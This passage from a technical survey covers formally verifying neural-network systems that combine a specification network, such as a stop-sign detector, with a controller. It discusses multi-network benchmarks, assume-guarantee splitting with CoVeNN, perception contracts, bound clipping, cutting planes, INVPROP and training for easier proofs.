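The stop-sign property has a trained detector in its "if" part, but no benchmark described up to 2026 does. The German traffic-sign benchmark, which sounds similar, tests whether small changes to a picture change the classifier's answer. In cGAN, the discriminator's "real or fake" score could have restricted the query to realistic pictures, but the property doesn't use it.

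The two control benchmarks come closer. In LSNC-ReLU, the property applies only to states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is a trained network. In cersyve, the conclusions have to hold only for states that the certificate marks as safe. In both, a verifier starts with a box of states and has to analyse a network to find out which ones the property applies to, as with a stop-sign detector.

Current tools solved nearly all of these instances, which is encouraging for low-dimensional queries but much weaker evidence for a detector that reads images. With at most six inputs, a verifier can split the input box into pieces and soon discard those where the "if" part is false. This isn't practical with hundreds or thousands of pixels.

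Engineers can also keep changing a certificate V until the property is provable, because any V that passes the test will do. A stop-sign detector, by contrast, has to recognise stop signs, so its developers can't choose whatever function is easiest to verify.

### Separate networks in one query

The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. Ladner and colleagues report that all of them now have a version in VNN-LIB 2.0, the format that allows several networks in one query. Each also has a 1.0 version, which tools could use when they didn't support something in the 2.0 version. The stacked benchmarks in this track could therefore still be used as single merged networks.

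Four benchmarks in the extended track, which is for less popular benchmarks, came only in the new format. Two of them, monotonic ACAS Xu and isomorphic ACAS Xu, appear to be the first to use the format's support for several networks. This is partly a guess from their names, because the organisers had not yet published descriptions. A monotonicity query compares two runs of the same network. "Isomorphic" suggests two networks with the same structure but different weights, as in the equivalence queries that VeryDiff handles. Each benchmark has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

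If each query pairs two full ACAS Xu networks, it contains 600 ReLUs. For monotonicity in one input, the two networks would share the other four inputs, leaving six free inputs. Such a query is fairly small and well suited to input splitting.

Several tools could handle these queries. Alpha-beta-CROWN scored 600 out of 600 in the extended track, so no tool beat it on any of the six benchmarks. CORA entered only the two ACAS Xu benchmarks and scored 158 in total, so it scored at least 58 on each. PyRAT's developers credit its ability to handle the new properties to their relational zonotopes, which track connections between inputs and networks. All these scores are relative to the best tool, so they don't measure what share of the instances each tool solved.

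The other two benchmarks that came only in the new format each list a single network. One concerns adaptive cruise control with a nonlinear property, and the other concerns a model with several types of input. They may need the new format for those features rather than for joining networks.

The old tools and format kept a multi-network system out of the NN4Sys benchmark. A learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record, can consist of several networks arranged as a tree. The first network's output determines which network in the next stage makes the prediction. NN4Sys reports that this switch was inconvenient or impossible to verify with existing tools, so it uses one larger network trained to replace the whole tree. A proof about the replacement may not hold for the original tree, because the two can give different answers.

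The switch is hard for ordinary bound propagation because a tiny change in the first network's output can select a different second network. A verifier could instead use a separate query for each second-stage network, checking that if the first network's output falls in the range that selects network i, then network i predicts the position to within the allowed error. A second stage with 100 networks would need 100 queries, each with a trained network in its "if" part. If the index looks up records by a single number, each query also has only one input, so input splitting should work well.

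Such a benchmark would test specification-style queries on a real system without the difficulty of images. The NN4Sys benchmark still used the single larger network in 2026, although the new format was available.

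## Splitting a query at the boundary between networks

A verifier can handle networks in series one at a time, without ever putting them into one query. Suppose network A feeds network B, A's inputs come from a region X, and the property requires B's output to be safe. The verifier chooses a set S of values that could pass from A to B, then proves two statements:

1. For every x in X, A(x) lies in S.
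2. For every z in S, B(z) is safe.

Together these prove the property, since for any x in X, the first statement shows that A(x) is in S, and the second shows that B(A(x)) is therefore safe. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because A guarantees that its output is in S and the proof about B assumes it. They used it on ordinary software decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. When a stacked query is split this way, the worst-case numbers of sign patterns add up instead of multiplying, and only one network has to fit in memory at a time.

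The method can fail on a true property. If the second proof fails at some point z in S, A may never output z, so the failure doesn't disprove the property. In the earlier chain, A outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and B adds them, with a true maximum of 1. The property "B's output is at most 1.5" is true, but no box works as S. The second proof fails on the unit square, which is the smallest box containing A's outputs, and the first proof fails on any smaller box. Both proofs would succeed if S also required the two values to add up to at most 1.

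### How CoVeNN finds the set

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that automates the search for S. CoVeNN cuts a network into a chain of subnetworks and runs an existing verifier, either NeuralSAT or alpha-beta-CROWN, on each.

CoVeNN first selects where to cut. Its criteria favor cuts between whole layers, because existing verifiers handle the resulting pieces well, and cuts that few values cross. They also favor late cuts, which Duong and colleagues expect to give more precise sets, and pieces as large as the verifier can manage, to reduce the number of pieces.

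Next, the verifier computes coarse bounds on the first subnetwork's outputs, uses the resulting box as the input region for the second subnetwork, and continues this way through the last subnetwork. If the last subnetwork's bounds prove the property, CoVeNN stops. Otherwise, it tries to shrink the boxes in up to four rounds.

In each round, a gradient search looks for inputs that push each interface value as low and as high as possible. The values it finds form a sampled box. This box is usually too small, since the search can miss the true extremes, while the coarse box is usually too large. CoVeNN therefore guesses a bound between the two. For an upper bound, the guess is

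sampled bound + F × (coarse bound − sampled bound),

where F is 1/3 or 1/2. To save time, it does this only for the interface values with the widest ranges.

The verifier then tries to prove each guess. A failed attempt can still tighten the box. Suppose the guess is y ≤ 3 and the verifier can show only that y − 3 ≤ 1. That proves y ≤ 4, so CoVeNN uses 4 as the new bound. CoVeNN therefore passes only proved bounds to the next subnetwork.

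The paper's example has two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The property is that output y₁ exceeds output y₂. One cut splits the network into two parts, and two values pass from the first part to the second.

| Box | First value | Second value | Do A's outputs stay inside? | Does B satisfy the property on the whole box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Proved | Not proved |
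| Sampled | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No | Yes |
| Interpolated | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | Not proved | Yes |
| Refined | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Proved | Proved |

When the verifier fails to prove the interpolated box, its bounds miss by 1 for the first value and by 2 for the second, which gives the refined box. (The slides of Duong and colleagues' conference talk mark the last column as failed for the sampled and interpolated boxes. But both lie inside the refined box, so the property must hold on them too. The interpolated numbers are also only illustrative, because the paper's stated factor of 0.5 would give ±3.5 and ±7.)

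CoVeNN returns only "proved" or "unknown", never SAT, because a point where the last subnetwork fails may not correspond to any real input. It is also incomplete, because it stops after four rounds and because sometimes no box works, as in the unit square example.

### What CoVeNN proved

The experiments covered 140 properties, 20 for each of seven networks. Each run had a one-hour time limit and used a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

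Three of the networks are variational autoencoders. These are the closest to a stacked query because each runs an encoder and a decoder in series. The property is that for every input within a small distance of a given image, the image the decoder rebuilds stays close to the given one. The other four networks are ResNets, image classifiers with connections that skip some layers, and their properties are ordinary local robustness.

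| Network | Layers | Neurons | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | The same, without refinement | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN with alpha-beta-CROWN | alpha-beta-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
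| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | | | 95 | 45 | 14 | 59 | 11 |

(The counts for each network come from the version of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* submitted for review. The conference talk gives the same totals of 95, 45 and 14.)

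Splitting alone was enough for most of the ResNet proofs, and refinement made a difference only at 18 blocks. On the autoencoders, splitting yielded 41 proofs that NeuralSAT couldn't find alone, and all of them needed refinement to tighten the boxes. A ResNet query covers small changes to one image and only requires the correct class to keep the highest score, so a fairly loose box may be enough, but an autoencoder query requires bounds on every pixel value of the reconstructed image.

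The comparison favours CoVeNN in a few ways. Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing tools couldn't solve, so a user shouldn't expect "nearly 7 times" as many proofs on ordinary queries. They also didn't tune alpha-beta-CROWN as its developers would, and several of that tool's heuristics don't support a type of layer that the decoders use.

None of the 140 properties has a known counterexample. At least one tool proved 98 of them, and no tool settled the other 42. CoVeNN's inability to return SAT therefore never counted against it on this test set. It would do worse on a benchmark like cGAN, where verifiers refuted 12 of the 21 instances in 2025. Even with perfect boxes, CoVeNN could settle at most nine of the 21. Running a gradient attack on the whole network first would find many of the counterexamples that CoVeNN can't report, since an attack needs far less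 memory than a proof.

### Memory as a limit on depth

On the smallest ResNet, NeuralSAT proved 11 properties with or without CoVeNN, but on the larger ResNets the ordinary verifiers ran out of memory.

In a separate test, Duong and colleagues measured how much memory the tools used on ten robustness properties for each of several ResNets. With 3, 6 or 9 blocks, both NeuralSAT and alpha-beta-CROWN finished every query, though some ended in "unknown". With 12 or more blocks, both ran out of memory on all ten. CoVeNN proved 7 of the ten properties with 12 blocks, 8 with 18 and 6 with 36. On the smaller networks, it proved the same number as NeuralSAT.

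Using the computer's 128 GB of main memory instead didn't help, because either the operating system stopped the verifiers or a single bounding pass took more than half an hour.

A verifier's memory use can grow faster than the network's depth. Suppose a network has k layers with n unstable ReLUs each, and the verifier tunes a separate set of slopes for each neuron it bounds. It then stores n² slopes for each pair of layers, or n²k(k − 1)/2 in total. If the network is cut in half, each half has about a quarter as many slopes, and the verifier needs only one half in memory at a time.

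A stacked query can therefore fail before any search begins because the combined network is too deep. Unrolling a control loop uses more memory to avoid a box between steps, which is the opposite of CoVeNN's trade-off. This stops working when the query needs more memory than the GPU has, as with the colour-image braking system that didn't fit on an H100.

### Why the interface should be narrow

If n values cross a cut, a box has 2n bounds to prove. The autoencoders are convenient to split because the encoder compresses the image before the decoder rebuilds it. Judging by their layer sizes, 256 values probably cross the narrowest point in the base and wide versions and 64 in the deep one, compared with 3,072 in the image.

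Even so, tightening takes a lot of time. When CoVeNN tried to tighten 64 values per round, it proved 83 of the 140 properties, because it left too many loose. With 128 values it proved 95. With 256 it proved 91 or 92, depending on F, because it ran out of time more often.

A narrow interface isn't enough to make splitting work. The deep autoencoder has the narrowest one, but CoVeNN proved at most 6 of its 20 properties. In the base version, refinement tightened about 91% of the interface values, reducing their ranges by 31%. In the deep version, it tightened only about 8%, reducing their ranges by 5%, and it was still running when time ran out on 15 of the 20 properties. The verifier apparently couldn't bound the encoder well enough to prove that its outputs stay within a small box.

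When a generator feeds a classifier, the boundary between them is a poor place to split the query. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the box around the generator's output has 6,144 bounds. Worse, the box lets every pixel vary independently, so it contains noisy images that the generator could never produce. The proof about the classifier would have to cover all of these images, even though the query includes the generator to exclude them.

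A later cut avoids much of this. In the aircraft taxiing system, the controller reduces the 128-pixel image to two estimates, so cutting after them leaves only four bounds to prove. But the generator and nearly all of the controller then stay in the same piece, so the split saves little memory.

### A detector and a controller that share an image

CoVeNN doesn't directly apply to the stop-sign query, because neither network feeds the other. The detector g and the controller f share only the image, so there is no point after it where the query could be split.

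Assume-guarantee reasoning could still split the query if someone found a set I of images for which two statements hold:

1. If g(x) = "yes", then x lies in I.
2. If x lies in I, then f(x) = "decelerate".

In the one-pixel version, the set I is all x ≥ 0.6, because the detector outputs "yes" only when x ≥ 0.6 and the car brakes whenever x ≥ 0.6. Proving each of these two facts involves just one network. With real images, the set I would have to contain every picture that g classifies as a stop sign and exclude the pictures for which the car shouldn't brake. Describing such a set would be close to writing a pixel-level definition of a stop sign, which nobody can do.

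The autoencoder property from Xie and colleagues compares the rebuilt image with the input x, so x has to cross the cut too, and the interface is no longer narrow. CoVeNN's autoencoder properties avoid this by comparing the rebuilt image with a fixed one.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, create a shared interface by changing the detector's input. The network they verify, developed by Audi, reads a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow. They train a small detector on the values in a late layer of this network rather than on images. The detector and the last layers of the driving network then share those values as input, so the verifier can leave out the layers that compute them.

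A split query still needs a set that contains the values at the boundary. Bounds computed from all possible images are very loose and cover images that look nothing like a road. Cheng and colleagues therefore used the range of each value over training images from a stretch of German motorway. Where these ranges alone were too loose, they also used the range of the difference between neighbouring values. There is no proof that the values for new images stay within these ranges, so a monitor has to check them while the car is driving.

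With this assumption, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests going straight on such a road, and they suspect the network itself is the cause.

This approach loses some of the benefits of a specification network. Xie and colleagues advise keeping the detector independent of the network under verification, but this detector relies entirely on that network's features. If the early layers miss a bend, the detector will probably miss it too, and the proof won't cover that image. Some concepts also can't be recovered from a late layer. A detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the driving network had already discarded that information.

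### Contracts for perception

A control loop has a natural interface between the part that estimates the vehicle's state from images and the part that acts on the estimate. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposes splitting the proof there. In its example, a car must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One contract requires the network to label a red light as red, and another requires the car to stop in time if the label is red. The paper suggests proving the first contract only in regions around clusters of training examples, with a monitor for inputs outside those regions. On one ACAS Xu network, Reluplex verified 177 such regions, though for 52 of them it ruled out only particular wrong answers.

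*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a perception contract, which gives each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. The contract's first requirement, conformance, is that the perception system's estimate lies in M(x) under every environmental condition considered. The second, correctness, is that the controller keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states if the estimate lies in M(x).

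These are the two statements of assume-guarantee reasoning, but letting the set depend on x preserves a link to x that a single box would lose. Suppose the distance to the next car can be anything from 0 to 60 metres and the estimate is never off by more than 2 metres. A single box bounds the estimate only between −2 and 62 metres, which is useless for deciding when to brake, whereas the contract bounds it to within 2 metres of the true distance.

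Correctness is the easier half, because it involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion. Researchers usually test conformance on data instead of proving it. Miao and colleagues used data to learn the reverse of a contract, which maps an estimate to the set of true states that could explain it, and had the controller act on the riskiest state in that set. This prevented 33 of 45 safety violations in simulated driving. They attribute the other 12 to states that the learned sets wrongly left out.

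The cGAN benchmark shows how a verifier could prove conformance, at least for the images a generator can produce. Each proof bounds the estimate for a small range of true distances, which establishes part of a perception contract, and many such proofs could cover the whole range. Each proof still requires a stacked query, because the query contains both the generator and the estimator, but it excludes the controller and the later time steps.

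In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave out the perception network and compute the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding requirement on the network's outputs that still keeps the system safe. Their case study is an aircraft taxiing system with a 24-layer network. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

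Dividing position and heading into three ranges each gives nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is far to one side and turned sharply, three of the nine are acceptable, so some wrong estimates do no harm. A finer division with 303 possible estimates took 82 seconds. The size of the perception network doesn't affect this time.

But Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network meets the assumption, so they use the assumption to monitor the network's outputs instead. In their probabilistic model, the chance that the network violates the assumption at least once approaches 1 as the run gets longer, so a system with this monitor would need a safe fallback.

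A statistical guarantee is stronger than testing but weaker than proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the states into regions and uses data to find an error bound for each region that holds with a chosen probability. Reachability analysis then uses these bounds in place of the perception network. The verifier doesn't have to bound that network, but the result holds only with some probability, and only if the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

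### Cutting the task or the proof

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, split a racing car's track, rather than the network, into five kinds of segment. They trained and verified a controller that can complete any track made of these segments, in any order. The proofs for consecutive segments can be combined only if every state in which the car can leave one segment is among the starting states covered by the next proof. The interface between proofs is therefore the car's state, which is far smaller than an image.

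A proof can also be split over time. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can't leave in one step. If all these states are safe, the system stays safe forever, so the verifier only has to consider one step. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) splits this one-step check into smaller ones because the controller network makes it hard to do all at once.

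The pieces can also go to different kinds of tool. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt et al., 2026) uses a neural network verifier to prove a property of the controller, then uses the result as a lemma in a general-purpose theorem prover. The paper proves that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for an unlimited time, which no finite amount of unrolling could show.

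## Reducing the cost while keeping one query

A query about a detector and a controller that read the same image cannot be split well, so both networks have to stay in one query. The verifier can still make better use of the constraints it has already computed, and engineers can choose networks that are easier to verify.

### Cutting away part of the region

When bound propagation fails to settle a subproblem, most verifiers discard the linear bounds they computed and split again. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reuses those bounds to remove inputs that can't be counterexamples.

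For example, in the one-pixel stop-sign query, the input x lies between −1 and 1, and a counterexample needs both g(x) ≥ 0.6 and f(x) ≤ 0.25. The first bounding pass gives g ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f ≥ 2x − 0.5. The condition on g therefore requires (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.6, which means x ≥ 0.2. The condition on f requires 2x − 0.5 ≤ 0.25, which means x ≤ 0.375.

Only the inputs from 0.2 to 0.375 remain, less than a tenth of the original range. The detector's ReLU is always active on this interval, so g(x) = x. Its output is therefore at most 0.375, which is too low for a detection. The solver returns UNSAT without any split, whereas the earlier proofs needed one ReLU split or two cuts of the input range.

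ReLU splits also supply constraints. Suppose a split deep inside g fixes z ≥ 0 for some neuron. Bound propagation has already produced a linear function of x that is never below z. That function must therefore also be at least 0, which is a linear constraint on x. The verifier can use this constraint to tighten bounds in f. The constraint rules out less of the input region when the linear function is a looser bound on z.

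### Relaxed and complete clipping

Zhou and colleagues' worked example has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and two ReLUs that read

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7.

Both ReLUs are unstable, since z₁ ranges from −2 to 22 and z₂ from −13 to 5. In the paper they belong to one network, but z₁ could just as well be in a detector and z₂ in a controller. Suppose the verifier splits on the first ReLU and takes the branch where z₁ ≤ 0.

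Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. The constraint requires x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6, and x₂ is at most 1, so x₁ is at most 1. The same constraint can be written as x₂ ≥ (x₁ + 6)/7, so x₂ is at least 5/7. Over the smaller box, z₂ is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.71, so the second ReLU is now inactive.

The verifier computes each new limit with one short formula, then evaluates its existing linear bounds over the smaller box, which tightens every neuron's range at once. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with about 10 seconds for a new bounding pass.

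The smaller box still contains points that break the constraint. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5/7, where z₂ is highest, z₁ is 2. Complete clipping avoids this error by keeping the constraint and using it to bound z₂ directly. It takes a multiplier β ≥ 0 and maximises

5x₁ − x₂ − 7 − β(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6)

over the original box. The bracket is never positive when the constraint holds, so every β gives a valid upper bound on z₂. The best β is either 0 or a value that makes the coefficient of x₁ or x₂ zero, here 5 or 1/7. The bounds are 5 for β = 0, about 1.86 for β = 1/7, and −3 for β = 5. The last is the exact maximum.

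With n inputs, the method only has to sort n such values. In a test on an ACAS Xu query, one round took 0.0028 seconds, while a commercial linear-programming solver, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and was about as accurate. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, and the bound is valid but may not be exact.

Both kinds of clipping make the second ReLU stable here. If the constant in z₂ were −4.2 instead of −7, relaxed clipping would give an upper bound of about 0.09, so the ReLU would remain unstable. Complete clipping would give an upper bound of −0.2, which makes it stable.

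The difference between relaxed and complete clipping matters far more for images. Suppose a detector's condition implies that the average of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, is at least 0.6. Any single pixel can still be 0 because the others can make up for it, so relaxed clipping can't narrow the range of any pixel. Complete clipping can use the condition directly. If the input to a neuron in the controller is the average minus 0.5, complete clipping can show that this input is at least 0.1, so the neuron's ReLU is stable.

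Doing this for every neuron in every subproblem would take too long, so Clip-and-Verify selects neurons with a score similar to those used to choose splits. Hjort and Rezine avoid some of the loss from boxes by building new coordinate axes from the linear bounds on unstable ReLUs.

### How much time clipping saves

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to alpha-beta-CROWN and tested it first on three competition benchmarks with few inputs. Each cell gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the instances proved.

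| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov, 40 proofs | 142 million, 115 s | 92 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu, 138 or 139 proofs | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys, 194 proofs | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The order of splitting and clipping also affects the number of subproblems. When the verifier split a region before clipping each half separately, relaxed clipping needed only 66 million subproblems on the Lyapunov benchmark.

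Subproblem counts overstate the gain from complete clipping. On the Lyapunov benchmark, complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems but reduced the total time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On NN4Sys, it nearly doubled the total time.

The gain is clearer on three harder stability proofs, which had a limit of three days each:

| Task | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
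|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 54 million, 27 min | 16 million, 8 min | 2.4 million, 2.4 min |
| Drone | Timeout | 2.6 billion, 58 h | 1.1 billion, 22 h |
| Drone, larger region | Timeout | Timeout | About 1.5 billion, 29 h |

(The paper's text says that the methods without clipping fail on these tasks, but the conference slides by Zhou and colleagues show the cart task finishing in 1,602 seconds. The cart's subproblem counts come from Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on cartpole*, a page of benchmark results with matching times.)

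For the cart and the first drone, the property covers only states where the Lyapunov function V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, a very thin shell inside a large box. The first drone has only six state variables, but the proof still took more than a billion subproblems. An image detector's condition could be just as selective and involve far more inputs.

### Cutting planes

Clipping tightens bounds with constraints on the input. Cutting planes do it with constraints on the neurons.

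Many solvers give each unstable ReLU a switch t, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. The relaxed problem also allows every value in between. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that excludes some of these fractional settings but no feasible setting of 0s and 1s. For example, if no two of three ReLUs can be active together, each pair gives an inequality such as t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1. These three inequalities still allow every switch to be 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Since at most one ReLU can be active, t₁ + t₂ + t₃ ≤ 1 is a valid cut that excludes this setting.

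*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends bound propagation to use any cut, including one that links neurons in distant layers. Its method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier and tunes the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps.

In a stacked query, a cut could also link neurons in different networks. In the earlier example where f and g both compute |x|, the joint relaxation bounds f − g only between −1 and 1. Two cuts requiring each ReLU in f to output no more than the corresponding ReLU in g would lower the upper bound to 0 without a split. Cuts can therefore tighten the bound as difference tracking does, if the solver finds the right ones.

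GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a commercial integer-programming solver. The solver runs on the CPU with its own branching turned off, while branch and bound runs on the GPU. On one of the three networks in oval20, a benchmark of small image classifiers, the average number of branches fell from about 208,000 to 2,600 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. On the harder oval21 benchmark, GCP-CROWN proved 23 properties, about twice as many as the best tools in the 2021 competition.

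This source of cuts stops working on large networks, because the integer-programming solver may not return any cuts before the time limit. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces BICCOS, a method that takes cuts from the verifier's own search. If the verifier has proved the subproblem where ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive, any remaining counterexample must have at least one of them active, which gives the cut t₁ + t₃ ≥ 1.

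That cut adds nothing within the same search, because every other branch already has one of the two ReLUs active. BICCOS therefore repeats the proof with fewer splits. If the proof succeeds with only ReLU 3 inactive, the cut becomes t₃ ≥ 1, which also tightens branches that never split on ReLU 3. Before the main search, BICCOS runs several short searches with different splits, since a cut found in one is valid in all of them.

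| Method | CIFAR-100 networks, proofs | TinyImageNet networks, proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 119 | 135 |
| Cuts from the integer-programming solver | 119 | 134 |
| BICCOS | 125 | 140 |

In the later Clip-and-Verify experiments, adding complete clipping to BICCOS raised the number of these properties proved from 121 to 131 and from 138 to 144.

These queries each involve one classifier and small changes to one image, but BICCOS could be especially useful when a detector g shares an input with f. Suppose the verifier proves, using splits in g alone, that g never outputs "yes" under a particular sign pattern. The resulting cut rules out that pattern for every pattern of f, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the proof for each one. Without such cuts, it avoids the repetition only if it happens to split g first.

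### Using the detector's condition to tighten bounds on f

Ordinary bound propagation computes a neuron's range from the input region alone. INVPROP, the method in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023), bounds each neuron only over inputs in that region that can also meet a constraint on the output, again by adding the constraint with a multiplier.

In the one-pixel query, the input to the controller's ReLU is 2x − 0.5, which ranges from −2.5 to 1.5. The condition g ≥ 0.6 and the relaxed bound g ≤ (x + 1)/2 imply that x ≥ 0.2. This raises the input's lower limit to −0.1 and makes the detector's ReLU active, so g equals x. In the second round, the condition therefore requires x ≥ 0.6, which raises the lower limit to 0.7. Both ReLUs are now stable, and the car always brakes.

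Kotha and colleagues found that repeated rounds also matter on real networks. In one control problem, the rounds reduced the total width of a layer's bounds by a factor of about 100.

How much a condition helps depends on how much of the input space it excludes. Suppose f has ten inputs between −1 and 1, a first-layer ReLU for each input, and a property that the verifier can settle only by fixing all ten signs. All 2^10 = 1,024 sign patterns can occur. Suppose the query also includes a detector with a single ReLU, g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀), and requires g(x) to exceed a threshold. If k of the inputs are negative, the sum is below 10 − k, so a high threshold rules out patterns with many negative inputs.

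| Condition | Patterns of f that can still occur |
|---|---|
| g ≥ 0 | 1,024 |
| g ≥ 1 | 1,013 |
| g ≥ 5 | 386 |
| g ≥ 8 | 11 |
| g ≥ 9.5 | 1 |

At a threshold of 9.5, every input must be at least 0.5. This makes all of f's ReLUs stable, so adding g removes the need for any search. At a threshold of 0, the condition excludes no inputs, because a ReLU's output is never negative. Adding g then only gives the verifier another unstable ReLU to handle.

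When g ≥ 8, any single input can still be −1, so no ReLU in f is stable at the start. But once the verifier splits on one input and takes the negative half, the other nine must all be positive. The detector's constraints therefore need to stay active throughout the search, even if they tighten no bounds in the first pass.

A real detector has many ReLUs, so the verifier starts with only a relaxed version of its condition. As a rough rule, for a fixed region, adding g shrinks the worst-case search only if its condition stabilises more ReLUs in f than remain unstable in g. Leaving g out of the stop-sign property would also change it to "the car always brakes", which should be false.

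Kotha and colleagues tested a case close to a specification network. They used INVPROP to enclose all the inputs that a small classifier accepted as familiar, where the classifier had an extra output for inputs unlike its training data. With a single convex shape, the enclosure was 4.39 times as large as the true region and took 3.8 seconds to compute. Cutting the input space into four pieces reduced the ratio to 1.14 and increased the time to 12 seconds. An exact solver limited to one convex shape took 26 minutes and reached a ratio of only 1.47, because the true region isn't convex.

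A verifier could use such an enclosure as the input region for f. But that network's input space was small enough to cover with four pieces. For images, a box is the practical shape, but it may shrink only a little, as in the earlier example with 784 pixels.

INVPROP gave smaller gains on a larger image network. On a version of the object detector YOLO with 167,000 neurons, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 48 of the 116 harder instances without INVPROP and 54 with it. Kotha and colleagues tightened the bounds of only the last two hidden layers, because the time needed to tighten every layer's bounds grows with the square of the network's depth.

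### Training for easier proofs

Training can reduce the number of unstable ReLUs before the solver starts, for example by adding a penalty of −tanh(1 + lu) for each ReLU, where l and u are the bounds on its input. Training then favours bounds on the same side of zero, which make the ReLU stable. The penalty is 0.96 for an unstable ReLU with l = −1 and u = 3, but −0.995 for a stable one with l = 0.5 and u = 4.

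Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) found in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that ordinary regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated networks, made exact verification much easier. Training for stable ReLUs then sped it up by a further factor of 4 to 13. They note that many of their methods also seem to compress the network.

Pruning compresses a network directly. Removing a whole neuron takes a ReLU out of the search, but removing only small weights may help much less when the input region is wide. For example, if a neuron reads 784 pixels between 0 and 1, with half of its weights at 0.09 and half at 0.01, its weighted sum can move by up to 19.6 from its midpoint. Removing the smaller weights only reduces this to 17.6, so the ReLU will probably stay unstable.

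Another option is to replace a ReLU that is nearly always active or inactive with a linear function. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* objects that methods like this no longer verify the original network. That is a serious problem for f, because the proof covers the car only if the car runs the modified network. It is less of a problem for a specification network like g, which may exist only for the proof. Engineers can prune or retrain g without changing the car's software, but must then check that g still recognises stop signs.

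Mao and colleagues found that interval training made bounds much tighter but greatly reduced accuracy. Training on sets of states made the navigation controller far faster to verify. Both results concern the networks being verified, however, and neither shows how well the training would work for an image detector.

Stability training can't usefully stabilise every ReLU in a detector. If all of them were stable over the whole space of images, the detector would be a linear function of the pixels. It would add no cases to the search, but a weighted sum of pixels can't recognise a stop sign at different positions and sizes. A more realistic aim is a detector whose ReLUs become stable after a few splits.

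### Cheaper detectors and weaker proofs

Making the specification network smaller is the simplest way to reduce computation, but it's also the easiest way to prove the wrong property. Xie and colleagues' tiny traffic-sign detectors are a likely example. Hanspal and Lomuscio found the same trade-off with image decoders, as proofs succeeded only with the less realistic ones.

If a detector recognises 99% of stop signs, the proof leaves out about 10 of every 1,000 images that contain one. At 90% it leaves out about 100, and the car could ignore all of those signs without violating the property. If the detector reports a sign that isn't there, the property still requires the car to brake, so the property may fail even though the car behaves correctly.

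Engineers can partly make up for a weak detector by lowering its threshold. A proof for g ≥ 0.3 also covers every image with g ≥ 0.6, and the detector will usually miss fewer signs at the lower threshold. But the proof must then cover more inputs, including more false alarms, so it is harder to complete and the property is more likely to be false. Researchers can measure missed signs and false alarms at each threshold on labelled images without running a verifier, and they should report those figures with the proof.

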